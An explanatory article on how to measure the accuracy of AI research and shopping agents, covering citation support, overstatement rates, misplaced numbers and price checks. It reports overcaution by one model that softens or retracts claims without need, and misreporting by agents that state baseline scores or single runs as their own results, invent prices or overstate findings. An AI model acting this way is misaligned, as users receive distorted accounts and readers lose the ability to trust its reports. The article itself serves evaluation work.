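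The links GPT-5.4 cites practically always lead to a working page, and nearly always to one on the right subject, but the page supports the sentence that cites it less than half the time. Newer models aren't always better. GPT-5.4 scores below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores far below Opus 4.5.

These rates are much lower than the 78–90% that Du and colleagues found for research agents a year earlier, but that doesn't mean citations got worse. Onweller and colleagues ran the models in their own agent, which required a minimum amount of searching, instead of testing the companies' research products. They also applied each link to the sentences before it, which creates more pairs that can fail. The relevance judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words, and if the same limit applied to the fact check, the judge would have missed any support further down.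 The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper describes. The share of questions on which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, and several of those shares, such as 16.7% and 83.3%, are impossible with 130 questions but fit 30.

The researchers then varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools.

| Maximum tool uses | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
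|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average drop was about 42 percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude), though the paper gives it as 42%. At every depth, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models can find suitable pages but get worse at matching information to the page it came from as the amount of material grows.

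That is plausible, but some of the drop could have a simpler explanation. An agent that can search only twice may write a short report with a few easy claims, while one that searches 150 times may attempt many specific ones. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to keep the claims the same and vary only the amount of reading. The starting points are also uncertain, because 78.6% could come from as few as 14 citations and 80.0% from as few as five. The decline is steady enough to take seriously, especially for Claude, but its exact size isn't reliable.

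All the models in these studies date from spring 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. None of the rates above should be used as the error rate of a research agent on sale in October 2026.

### Linking claims to evidence while the agent writes

All of this checking reconstructs a record the agent could have kept. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents store the evidence for each claim as they work. It argues for a design and doesn't test a finished system.

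The record would be a graph connecting extracts from sources, reasoning steps and claims. Each connection would have a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and a supporting connection would also have a strength between 0 and 1. In the magnesium report, the claim that magnesium helps people fall asleep faster would lead back to the exact sentence in the eight-week trial. The larger trial that found no difference would have a "contradicts" connection to the same claim, so a reader could see that the report had left that trial out.

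Rasheed and colleagues suggest four measures for such a record:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- Provenance soundness is the share of claim-and-source pairs in which the strength of support exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent detects and reports.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes that an expert needs to verify a claim.

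The paper's basic requirement is that verifying a report must take far less effort than producing it. Today's reports don't meet it. If a stored passage cut the checking time from two minutes to 30 seconds per claim-source pair, checking the 109 pairs in an average OpenAI report would take about 55 minutes instead of more than three and a half hours. The paper doesn't test how much time stored passages actually save.

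Building the graph and checking it while writing takes computing power and delays the report. Rasheed and colleagues say that other systems with graph-based memory have reduced costs, and that automated checks of the graph take milliseconds per claim. That may be enough time to look up a stored link, but deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes a language model. Han and colleagues' figures are a better guide to the cost. With GPT-5-mini, checking 20 claims at a time cost $3.46 per 1,000 claims, against $12.84 for checking them one by one, and was also more accurate. At $3.46 per 1,000, the 109 pairs would cost about 38 cents. Having software select passages first cut the price to $0.95 per 1,000 claims but lowered F1 from 91.6 to 87.3. The expense is therefore a minor concern for a report that someone will rely on. The delay is harder to judge because Rasheed and colleagues argue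 that it is worth accepting but don't measure it.

Rasheed and colleagues disagree with those who say that better models or ordinary activity logs will make the graph unnecessary. They argue that a reader needs to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is right, and that a log shows which pages an agent opened but not how it got from a page to a conclusion. Both arguments are sound, but they don't show that the graph would be accurate. A model would still assign the strengths and labels, and it could mark a weak passage as strong support. An agent could also write a claim from memory and attach a convincing passage afterwards.

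Anthropic already offers developers a limited version of this, a citation feature that points to the exact characters in a source document, as Onweller and colleagues note. The checker no longer has to search for the passage, but someone still has to read it and decide whether it supports the claim.

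## Measuring overstatement

An overstated claim usually matches its source in subject, numbers and direction, and differs only in strength. A checker who asks whether the page supports the claim will often find a passage that looks right and answer yes. The partial-support grade doesn't separate these claims from half-supported ones, and DeepTRACE's confidence rating measures how confident the answer's wording is, not the source's. To measure overstatement, the checker has to compare the two texts and decide whether the report's claim is stronger than the source's, weaker, or about the same.

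### Six things to compare

Suppose an eight-week observational study of 48 women aged 60–75 found that users of a supplement reported fewer headaches, and a report cites the study for the sentence "The supplement prevents headaches in older adults."

| What to compare | Source | Report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population and scope | 48 women aged 60–75 | Older adults | Adds men and people over 75 |
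| Certainty | The women's own reports, from a small sample | A plain fact | Drops the reasons for doubt |
| Cause or correlation | Users had fewer headaches | The supplement prevents them | Turns a correlation into a cause |
| Size of effect | Fewer headaches | Prevents headaches | Suggests that the headaches stop |
| Time | Eight weeks | Present tense, no limit | Suggests a lasting effect |
| Weight of evidence | One study | No study mentioned | Sounds like settled knowledge |

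Most of the overstatement comes from the word "prevents". Women who take a supplement may also sleep better or drink less, so an observational study can't show that the supplement made the difference. The comparison of time includes how recent the evidence is, so "new research shows" would also be an overstatement if the study dated from 2009.

Adding "may" to the report's sentence would fix the certainty but leave the wrong population and the causal claim. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) uses a notation that splits a claim into four parts: a hypothesis, its strength, the boundary within which it applies, and its status (possible, supported, demonstrated and so on). According to the paper, matching a claim to its evidence can mean changing any of these parts, and implied claims have to match the evidence as well as literal ones. A careful sentence about the 48 women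 would still mislead under the heading "How to prevent headaches after 60".

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) defines overclaiming as exaggerating scope, certainty or exclusivity. Exclusivity is also worth measuring in shopping reports, where "a quiet vacuum cleaner" can easily become "the only quiet vacuum cleaner".

The checker can't judge the weight of evidence from the cited page alone. If the agent found five studies of the supplement and cited only the one with the best result, the sentence might match its source and still overstate the evidence. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) tries to detect this from an agent's search records. Its method predicts which way each document in the search results points. It then estimates the average direction of the whole pool from the documents the agent read, correcting for how likely the agent was to pick each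 one. Compared with a plain average of the documents read, this reduced the error by 9.2% on questions from medical reviews and by 60.1% on records from an open research agent. A tester with a handful of reports can simply count how many of the retrieved studies agree with the conclusion.

### Overstatement and understatement rates

The checker marks each claim as overstated, understated or matched. Claims with no basis in the cited source stay out of the count, because there is nothing to compare them with. If n claims have a basis in their source, O of them are overstated and U are understated, then

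overstatement rate = O / n

understatement rate = U / n

net difference = (O − U) / n

If 80 of a report's 100 claims have a basis in their source, and 20 of those 80 are overstated and 4 understated, the overstatement rate is 25%, the understatement rate is 5%, and the net difference is +20 percentage points. If another agent overstates 16 of its 80 such claims and understates 16, its net difference is zero, although 40% of them have the wrong strength. The net difference shows whether an agent overstates more often than it understates, but doesn't measure how often it is wrong, so testers should always publish it with the two rates.

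Some claims overstate a finding in one respect and understate it in another. If a trial showed that a drug cut headaches by a third in women aged 60–75, the claim "the drug may slightly reduce headaches in older adults" makes the population too broad and the effect too weak. Such claims need their own category, because otherwise their classification depends on which change the checker notices first.

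### Press releases and certainty scores

Researchers were comparing how strongly different texts state their claims long before research agents existed. Health press releases were an early subject, because a finding passes from a journal article to a press release to a news story and can be overstated at each step. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites three such studies, including one by Sumner and colleagues (2016) on press releases and health news, for an estimate that people inflate around 30% of scientific findings when communicating them through the media. Other researchers built software to recognize causal language, and Yu and colleagues (2020) used this approach to compare papers with their press releases.

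Pei and Jurgens (2021) developed a model that scores how certain a scientific sentence sounds on a scale from 1 to 6. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* uses the average score across all the sentences in an answer as a proxy for overclaiming, because no dedicated measure existed.

A score for a single text is hard to interpret. According to *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), claims tend to be strongest in the formal sciences and weakest in the humanities and social sciences, so a sentence that sounds bold in sociology could be ordinary in mathematics. Belem and colleagues tested scoring models of this type and found that most texts got high scores, which made it hard to distinguish moderately certain texts from very certain ones. Comparing a claim with its source avoids both problems.

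Counting words such as "show" and "demonstrate" isn't enough to measure overstatement. In *RIGOURATE* (2026), which scores exaggeration in scientific papers, those verbs became slightly less common as overstatement rose, while words like "will", "guaranteed", "fully" and "exactly" became more common.

### Peters and Chin-Yee on summaries of research

The best-known study of overstatement by language models is Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The abstracts and articles came from leading medical and general science journals.

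The researchers looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- A generic makes a statement about a whole category without a number or a word like "some", as in "parental warmth is protective".
- A present-tense conclusion extends a result beyond the people studied, as when "did not result in" becomes "does not increase".
- An action-guiding conclusion recommends something, as when a description of a diet's results becomes advice to consider the diet.

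A text counted as generalized if it had at least one of these, and as restricted otherwise. One original said that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's version described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", with no dose, comparison or time limit.

The table gives results for 100 medical abstracts. "Broadened" means a restricted abstract got a generalized summary, and "narrowed" means the reverse. The last column gives results for a prompt that included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

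| Model | Broadened | Narrowed | Net | Net when asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 | +69 | +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 | +45 | +60 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 | +26 | +67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 | +21 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 | +20 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 | +11 | +4 |

Asking for accuracy made every model tested this way except Claude more likely to produce generalized conclusions. Across models, it roughly doubled the odds. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as telling people not to think of something brings it to mind, but they didn't test this.

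Of the 100 abstracts, 20 already had a generalized conclusion, so the models could narrow those 20 and broaden the other 80. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 89% of the 80 and narrowed 10% of the 20, which is a strong tendency to broaden. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 18% and narrowed 15%, which is almost no tendency either way, though 20 abstracts are too few to be sure.

The measure also depends heavily on verb tense. In the paper's breakdown of changes by type for the older models, the number of broadened summaries equals the number that switched from past to present tense in all eight combinations of model and prompt. GPT-4 Turbo introduced a generic in 51 of 200 summaries, but only 41 counted as broadened, because a summary couldn't count if its abstract was already generalized in some other way. A switch to the present tense can mislead, but it can also be ordinary summary style. The figures are therefore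 better evidence that the models used broader wording than of how many readers would form a false belief.

The researchers also compared the models with people, using 100 medical articles that experts had summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek wrote 600 summaries of the same articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect. These experts write for other experts, so the gap might be smaller if the models were compared with university press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate.

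Odds ratios sound larger than the differences in percentages behind them. The paper describes LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely to generalize than the abstracts, but 89% of the summaries and 20% of the abstracts did so, a ratio of about 4.5. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than experts to oversimplify, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, but the comparison with experts covered 600 summaries, none of them from Llama.

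### Newer models err in both directions

The models in that study are now old. Research on newer models has measured related things instead of repeating the experiment, and its results are less uniform.

Belem and colleagues looked only at certainty. They asked models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, to rewrite the scientific ones as *New York Times* reporting, and to simplify the radiology ones for patients. A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each original with its rewrite, both unlabeled, and chose the one that sounded more certain. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and opposite verdicts counted as a tie. The table shows the results for news rewriting of 397 sentences.

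| Model | More certain | Less certain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | +30.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | +24.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | +13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | +7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | +2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | −15.9 |

The paper concludes that language models generally inflate certainty, and most of the models it tested did, but GPT-5.4 understated certainty on this task twice as often as it overstated it. Claude's smallest model did badly on this task, although older Claude models were the most faithful in the generalization study. A model's record on one dimension may therefore reveal little about its record on another.

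Summarizing whole abstracts is closer to what research agents do. In tests on 500 abstracts that included summarizing, paraphrasing and simplifying, five models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. This part of the method hasn't yet been validated against human judgments.

Repeated paraphrasing can make overstatement worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% sounded more certain after one round and 40% after five. For scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first round. Growth over repeated rounds is a concern for research agents in which subagents condense what they read and a lead agent rewrites it, though nobody has shown the same growth in those systems.

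The two studies disagree about remedies. With the temperature (a setting for randomness) at zero, Peters and Chin-Yee found much less generalization, whereas Belem and colleagues found more distortion of certainty. Instructions helped more in the newer study. Telling models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty cut the share of distorted news rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%. It also brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance, so a test that measured only the net difference would miss most of the remaining distortion.

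The newest GPT models can be too cautious. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%. When asked only to polish the text, neither model added unsupported caution.

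Some of Astra's caution was justified. Two PhD students read the full papers and checked 58 claims from revisions in which Astra had to address a reviewer's likely concerns. They agreed that Astra had changed 48 of the claims, and that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. But they also agreed that 36 of the 60 qualifications they checked from Astra and two other models gave a careful reader no new information. Apparent understatements need a second check against the full evidence, because a weaker claim may correct an exaggeration in the source. Similarly, a report that repeats an exaggerated abstract will pass an overstatement check that uses only the abstract.

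This caution also raises the overall scores that AI reviewers give, which fell by 0.82 points out of 10 when Liao and colleagues removed only the added qualifications. Four human readers compared Astra's review-ready revisions with its merely polished ones and found the review-ready ones harder to read. Training a research agent to score well with a judge model could therefore produce reports full of needless caveats.

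### Real numbers attached to the wrong thing

A number can appear in the source and still mislead readers about the size of an effect, because it measures something other than that effect. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied this problem in papers by AI agents that run their own experiments. The papers come from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark that saves every file an agent produces, so a checker can trace each number in a paper to the experiment behind it.

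Annotators examined 256 numbers from 18 papers. For each number, they saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries in the agent's result files, and they could also search the other files. They didn't see the output of the researchers' checking software. A second annotator labeled 48 of the numbers without seeing the first annotator's labels.

Of the 256 numbers, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors. Among the other 211, the annotators traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 existed in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 had no source in the files. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%) were real values in the wrong place, or 81% after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample. These are shares of the unsupported numbers, not of all numbers. Some of the mix-ups were striking:

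- One paper credited its proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline it was supposed to beat.
- Another gave the result of a single run as the average of three.
- A third reported a cost multiplier of 1.57, a figure that appeared in the files only as a time of 1.57 seconds.

The first two could make a result look better or more reliable than it was. But the annotators didn't label which errors made the agent look better, so the study doesn't give an overstatement rate.

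Checking only that a number appears somewhere in the files accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported ones. The researchers' software also compares the words around the number with the words that label each entry:

score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| · |C|)

where C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words attached to the entry. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched an entry called "half_chain_entropy_bits" and scored 0.38. In another, a result of 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a setting that scored 0.11, just below the threshold of 0.12. To guard against chance matches, the software repeats the search with up to ten nearby false values, and the real one has to beat them all.

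The software certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and the annotators agreed with 78 of those (92%). But more than half of the numbers it didn't certify were also traceable, so failing its test doesn't mean a number is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, found nearly all the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong place.

These findings all come from one benchmark, and a research agent that reads the web works from pages instead of result files. But checking its reports also takes more than finding the right number in the source. A search for "12" might find 12 minutes, 12 weeks or 12 participants, so the checker should confirm what the number measures, for which group, over what period and compared with what.

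### Agreement between graders

Strength can look like a matter of taste, in which case an overstatement rate would mostly reflect who did the grading. Researchers test this by having several people grade the same items. A common measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which two graders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each grader marks 20% of claims as overstated and they agree on 90% of all claims, p_e is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 and κ is about 0.69. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that can handle many graders.

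| Study | What the graders decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Whether a text has a broad conclusion, by written criteria | κ = 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Whether a number belongs to the result described | κ = 0.89 |
| Liao and colleagues | Whether a paper supports a claim, and whether a change to it is warranted | κ = 0.68 to 0.83 |
| Belem and colleagues | Which of two texts sounds more certain | α ≈ 0.25 |

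Agreement was high when graders looked for specific features and low when they compared general impressions. Training may explain part of the difference, since Belem and colleagues recruited their 129 graders online, while the other studies mostly used researchers. The 0.89 agreement score is also a little high. It was 0.75 before the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules, and in a separate test that annotator matched their own earlier labels only 75% of the time.

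The objection therefore holds for the question "Is this exaggerated?" but is much weaker for "Does the report include men when the study had only women?" Grading each dimension separately, with written rules and examples, turns most of the judgment into specific questions like the second one. Certainty will probably remain the hardest dimension to grade. Averaging the scores of many graders helps, and in the certainty study the judge model's scores correlated better with the group's average (0.47) than a typical individual's did (0.34). A tester can then correct the measured rates for the graders' remaining errors. However, high agreement doesn't make a measure meaningful, as the role of verb tense in the generalization study shows.

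### Simplifying for lay readers

Some broad statements are useful. People who read about a headache supplement want to know whether it might help them, not only what happened to 48 women. Grawitch objects, in the subtitle of *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, that what counts as a mistake depends on what summaries are for. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generalizations can be justified and can make science easier to understand. They judged only whether each summary went further than the original, not whether the evidence warranted the generalization.

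Readers may interpret a generalization differently from its writer. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" could be about most patients or only some. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli et al., 2025) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such sentences and found that their interpretations differ. A summary that a scientist would take as shorthand could give a patient false confidence.

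Simplifying a text doesn't have to strengthen its claims. In the certainty study, four of the five models tested on both tasks distorted radiology sentences less often when they simplified them for patients than when they paraphrased them. A simple summary of the supplement study could be "In a small eight-week study, older women who took the supplement said they had fewer headaches, but we can't tell whether the supplement was the reason." This is longer than "The supplement prevents headaches in older adults" but no harder to understand.

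## Checking prices, availability and specifications in shopping reports

Checking prices and specifications takes less judgment than checking strength of wording, because a checker can compare the V3's price in the report with the price on the shop's page. Most of the work is finding the right page, since the V3 may come in several versions and two shops can charge different prices for the same version at the same time.

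### The procedure

The checker first identifies the exact product in the report, preferably by the manufacturer's model number or the number under the barcode. Without either, the checker notes the size, memory, color and model year, and whether the item is new or refurbished. Agents sometimes mix up versions of a product. In an informal test described in newmoney's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude και Alexa*, the BBC asked the free versions of four assistants for the best Black Friday deal on a 55-inch television. ChatGPT suggested a 55-inch TCL set, but the sidebar prices, from £379 to £814, were for the 50-inch version.

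OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* explains that ChatGPT may write simplified product titles because merchants use different titles for the same item. A simplified title could easily omit the part that identifies the version. If the report doesn't give enough detail to identify the product, the checker should record it as unidentifiable instead of picking the version that makes the report right.

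The checker next opens the page of the shop that the report names or links to, selects the right version of the product and saves the page as soon as the report is ready. A different price at another shop doesn't prove the report wrong. When Product Rise ran the same searches in Google's AI Mode and in ordinary Google Search, prices differed for 38% of the products it tracked, according to Digital Trends' *Google's AI Mode shows the same products at higher prices*. The main seller also differed nearly half the time, so many of the mismatched prices may have been correct for different shops. The price ChatGPT shows first usually comes from the first merchant on its list, who may not be the cheapest.

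The checker then compares each fact with the saved page.

| Fact | What to compare | Invented example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Amount and currency for this version | The report gives the V3's price without its battery |
| Tax and shipping | Whether the amount includes them | The V3 at $249 plus $15 shipping "beats" a rival at $255 delivered |
| Stock | Whether the shop can deliver this version to the buyer | The shop has only the red V3, and the buyer wants black |
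| Specifications | Value, unit and any condition | The report drops "on the lowest setting" from the running time |
| Current model | Whether the maker has released a successor | The report calls the V3 the latest model after the V4 has come out |

Availability needs a separate check because a report can give the correct price for an unavailable product. In the BBC's test, ChatGPT recommended a Hisense television at £649 from John Lewis and Richer Sounds as a safer choice because those shops offered longer warranties, but neither shop still listed it.

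Shops also make errors when they copy specifications, so the manufacturer's manual is a useful second source. The checker can record separately whether a claim is true and whether it matches the shop's page.

The manufacturer's site usually shows whether a product has a successor. Enter.co reports that in the Product.ai test discussed below, the free version of Gemini recommended Sony's WH-1000XM5 all five times it was asked about headphones for travel, although Sony had replaced it with the XM6. The older model was still on sale and might have been a good buy for some people, but presenting it as current was an error.

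Checking these details doesn't show that an offer is genuine, because an agent can correctly quote the price of a fake listing. In a simulation reported in Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, nine models chose among listings that included an obvious fake, such as a $6 candle with a perfect rating next to candles at $24 to $40. They bought the fake 37% of the time.

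### Setting tolerances and calculating error rates

Before seeing any results, the tester has to decide how far a reported price can differ from the saved page and still count as correct. Suppose a report lists 100 prices. Eighty match the saved pages to the cent, seven are off by less than 1% (mostly through rounding, such as $250 for $249), five match only if the tester ignores shipping, and eight are wrong under any rule. The price error rate is 20% if only exact matches count, 13% if the tester allows differences under 1%, and 8% if the tester also ignores shipping.

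A price can count as correct if it is within 1% or $1 of the actual price, whichever is smaller, unless the difference takes the product over the buyer's limit. For example, if a report lists a product at $500 but it sells for $501, it is a wrong answer for someone who can spend at most $500. A specification can count as correct if it matches after rounding, so "2.6 kg" is fine for 2.58 kg.

The saved page used to check a price also needs an age limit. A tester might accept a page saved within an hour of the answer during a sale and within 24 hours otherwise, and mark the price as undetermined if the page falls outside that limit. The limit can be much longer for a weight or a screen size, provided the maker hasn't revised the product. These limits are matters of judgment, and testers should publish them with the result.

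The two basic rates are then

price error rate = wrong prices / prices the checker could verify

attribute error rate = unsupported attribute claims / attribute claims the checker could verify

where an attribute is any stated feature of the product, such as its material or battery life. The tester should also publish the number of claims left out of each denominator, because products that are hard to identify or no longer on sale may be the ones that agents get wrong most often.

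### Checking claims against a fixed catalog

Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, avoided the problem of changing prices by building their own shop, with 10,000 products whose prices and stock never change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played customers who each wanted a particular set of items, and eight agents served them. The agents ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 20 to 35 billion parameters.

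After each conversation, a judge model extracted the agent's concrete claims and sorted them into three types. An action claim is about something the agent did, such as adding a hat to the cart. A numeric claim concerns a price, the stock or the cart's total, and an attribute claim describes a product. Software compared the action claims with the log and the numeric claims with the catalog and the reconstructed cart. Claude compared each attribute claim with the product's catalog entry and labeled it supported, embellished, contradicted or ungrounded. The overall score for a conversation is

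H = 1 − |B| / |V|

where |V| is the number of claims that could be verified and |B| the number that failed.

| Agent | Bought exactly what the customer wanted | Numeric errors | Attribute errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 57% | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 54% | 3.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 53% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 49% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 45% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
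| Qwen3.5 27B | 41% | 1.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 30% | 2.9% | 25.2% |

All eight agents had a higher error rate for attributes than for numbers, so a test limited to prices would have made them look more accurate than they were. A test limited to purchases could also mislead. GPT-OSS filled the cart correctly more often than Qwen3.5 27B but had about four times the attribute error rate. In one conversation, GPT-OSS described black licorice as "slightly crunchy", although the catalog listed it as chewy. The customer chose another licorice and the final cart was exactly right, so checking only the cart would have counted the conversation as a complete success.

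The error rates are averaged over conversations, so they can differ from the share of all claims that were wrong. If one conversation has a single attribute claim, which is wrong, and another has nine, of which one is wrong, the average of the two rates is 56%, although only 2 of the 10 claims are wrong. A tester who wants the chance that any given claim is wrong should pool the claims from all conversations before calculating the rate.

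The numeric rates are more reliable than the attribute rates because software made the comparison, although a model still had to extract the claims. The attribute rates depend on Claude's judgment. When GPT-5.4 regraded conversations from two of the agents, the average overall score fell from 0.90 to 0.85, and the two judges' scores correlated at only 0.60. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde looked at some of the largest disagreements and found that GPT-5.4 was stricter about unsupported attributes, but they didn't compare either judge with human graders. The models are also much smaller than those behind the leading commercial assistants, and the agents worked with a tidy catalog in which every entry was correct by definition.

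### Tests of commercial assistants

The commerce verification company Product.ai ran the largest recent test of commercial assistants. It asked the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 shopping questions five times each and collected 8,794 responses, according to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026). Of the 913 prices that Product.ai could verify, 85% matched the current listed price. The other prices, about 137, were wrong by a median of $300.

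Cawley (2026), in *Study*, quotes the researchers as finding "almost no middle ground between exactly right and badly wrong". That pattern fits prices taken from the wrong version of a product, such as a laptop with more memory or a mattress in another size, better than it fits slightly outdated prices, but the published figures don't establish the cause. A median error in dollars also doesn't show how large the error is relative to the price. A $300 error is 15% of the price of a $2,000 television but 60% of the price of a $500 vacuum cleaner.

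Product.ai also counted costly errors, which could cost the buyer money, such as a wrong price or an important feature the product lacks. menow.fr's *Vous utilisez Gemini pour acheter ?* gives separate figures for facts that the assistant may have invented.

| Assistant | Costly errors, free version | Costly errors, paid version | Possibly invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | not given | 14% | not given |
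| ChatGPT | 19% | 17% | 6% free, 7% paid |
| Claude | 44% | 21% | not given |
| Gemini | 56% | 54% | 20% free, 21% paid |

Paying helped Claude's users a lot but made little difference for ChatGPT or Gemini users. A Perplexity spokesperson dismissed the criticism, and the other three companies didn't respond to questions about it. Product.ai benefits commercially if shoppers distrust AI assistants. It also ran the test through APIs instead of the consumer apps, as Enter.co points out, so the 85% figure doesn't measure the price accuracy of ChatGPT's shopping research or any other shopping feature.

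In a simpler test, WIRED asked ChatGPT for the magazine's own top picks. ChatGPT linked to the correct page but named other products. Readers can catch this error only by comparing the named products with the list on the page. A few examples like this aren't enough to estimate an error rate.

BeSeenByAI took 136 websites that showed no price and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, with web search on, how much each brand cost. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* reports that 78.5% of the responses still stated a price, compared with 96.7% for 50 pages that did show one.

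This doesn't mean 78.5% of the responses contained an invented price. About a third of the answers for the 136 sites didn't cite the brand's own site, and many of the outside citations were to review sites such as G2 and Capterra, whose prices may be old or may be right. The test was also run only once, and BeSeenByAI sells services that make companies more visible to AI systems, so it profits if companies worry about this problem.

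### Why disagreement isn't an error rate

Product.ai's most widely quoted figure, 86%, is the share of questions (187 of 217) on which at least two of the answers contradicted each other on a checkable fact. Cawley's headline misreports it as how often assistants are wrong.

With eight versions of the assistants and five attempts each, every question got about 40 answers. If each answer independently has a chance e of containing an error that sets it apart from the rest, the chance of at least one such answer among n is

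1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 5% and n = 40, this is 87%. Assistants that answered correctly 95% of the time could therefore produce roughly the 86% that Product.ai found, so that figure is weak evidence of how often a single answer is wrong. Real errors aren't independent, and this calculation doesn't show that the true error rate was 5%. An earlier Product.ai study found conflicts on 78% of 200 questions, with only 20 answers to each. The increase to 86% may partly reflect the larger number of answers, because the formula gives 64% for n = 20.

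Two conflicting answers can also both be right. BeSeenByAI found that the assistants gave different prices for 39.2% of the sites where it could compare them, and checked all 38 cases by hand:

- In 17, the assistants had compared different plans or billing periods.
- In 10, at least one price was wrong for the right company.
- In 6, an assistant had described another business with the same name.
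- In 4, the prices were effectively identical, and the last was the researchers' own data error.

Of the 38 conflicts, 16 involved a wrong price or the wrong company. Even these errors may not be made up, because an assistant can accurately copy a wrong number from an old page.

Agreement between answers isn't proof of accuracy either. Gemini's five identical recommendations of the Sony headphones would pass any consistency test. Comparing answers is still an easy way to decide what to check first, since two different prices for the same version, seller and time can't both be right. In Product.ai's earlier study, which asked each question five times, Gemini's answers contradicted each other on 30% of questions, Claude's on 26%, ChatGPT's on 20% and Perplexity's on 8%. A tester with limited time could start with the facts that changed between runs, but would also need to check a random sample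 of those that didn't.

### Causes at the shop and causes in the model

Sometimes the agent can't read the price. BeSeenByAI audited 1,101 pricing pages and found that 32.8% showed no price to an automated reader. About four in ten of those companies left the price out on purpose, for example because they negotiate with each customer. Most of the other pages had no usable price. On a smaller number, a script loaded the price after the page opened, so an agent that fetches only the page's basic text misses a price that a person would see in a browser.

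Search Engine Journal's *AI Agents Are Failing To Read B2B Pricing, Study Warns* describes a similar test by Siteline, which sent a Claude agent to research 100 business software products. When the agent encountered access errors or hidden prices, it often used third-party pages that may have been out of date. About 30% of its runs had at least one search or retrieval error, according to Forrester's *ai agents cant read your pricing thats becoming a revenue problem*.

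A missing price doesn't explain why an agent states a number anyway. The agent could write "No price found", or give the review site's price with its date and source. Ben Pines, co-founder of BeSeenByAI, says brands are responsible for fixing the problem; brands are also his company's customers. His own test suggests the assistants are partly to blame, since most of their answers included a price for sites that showed none.

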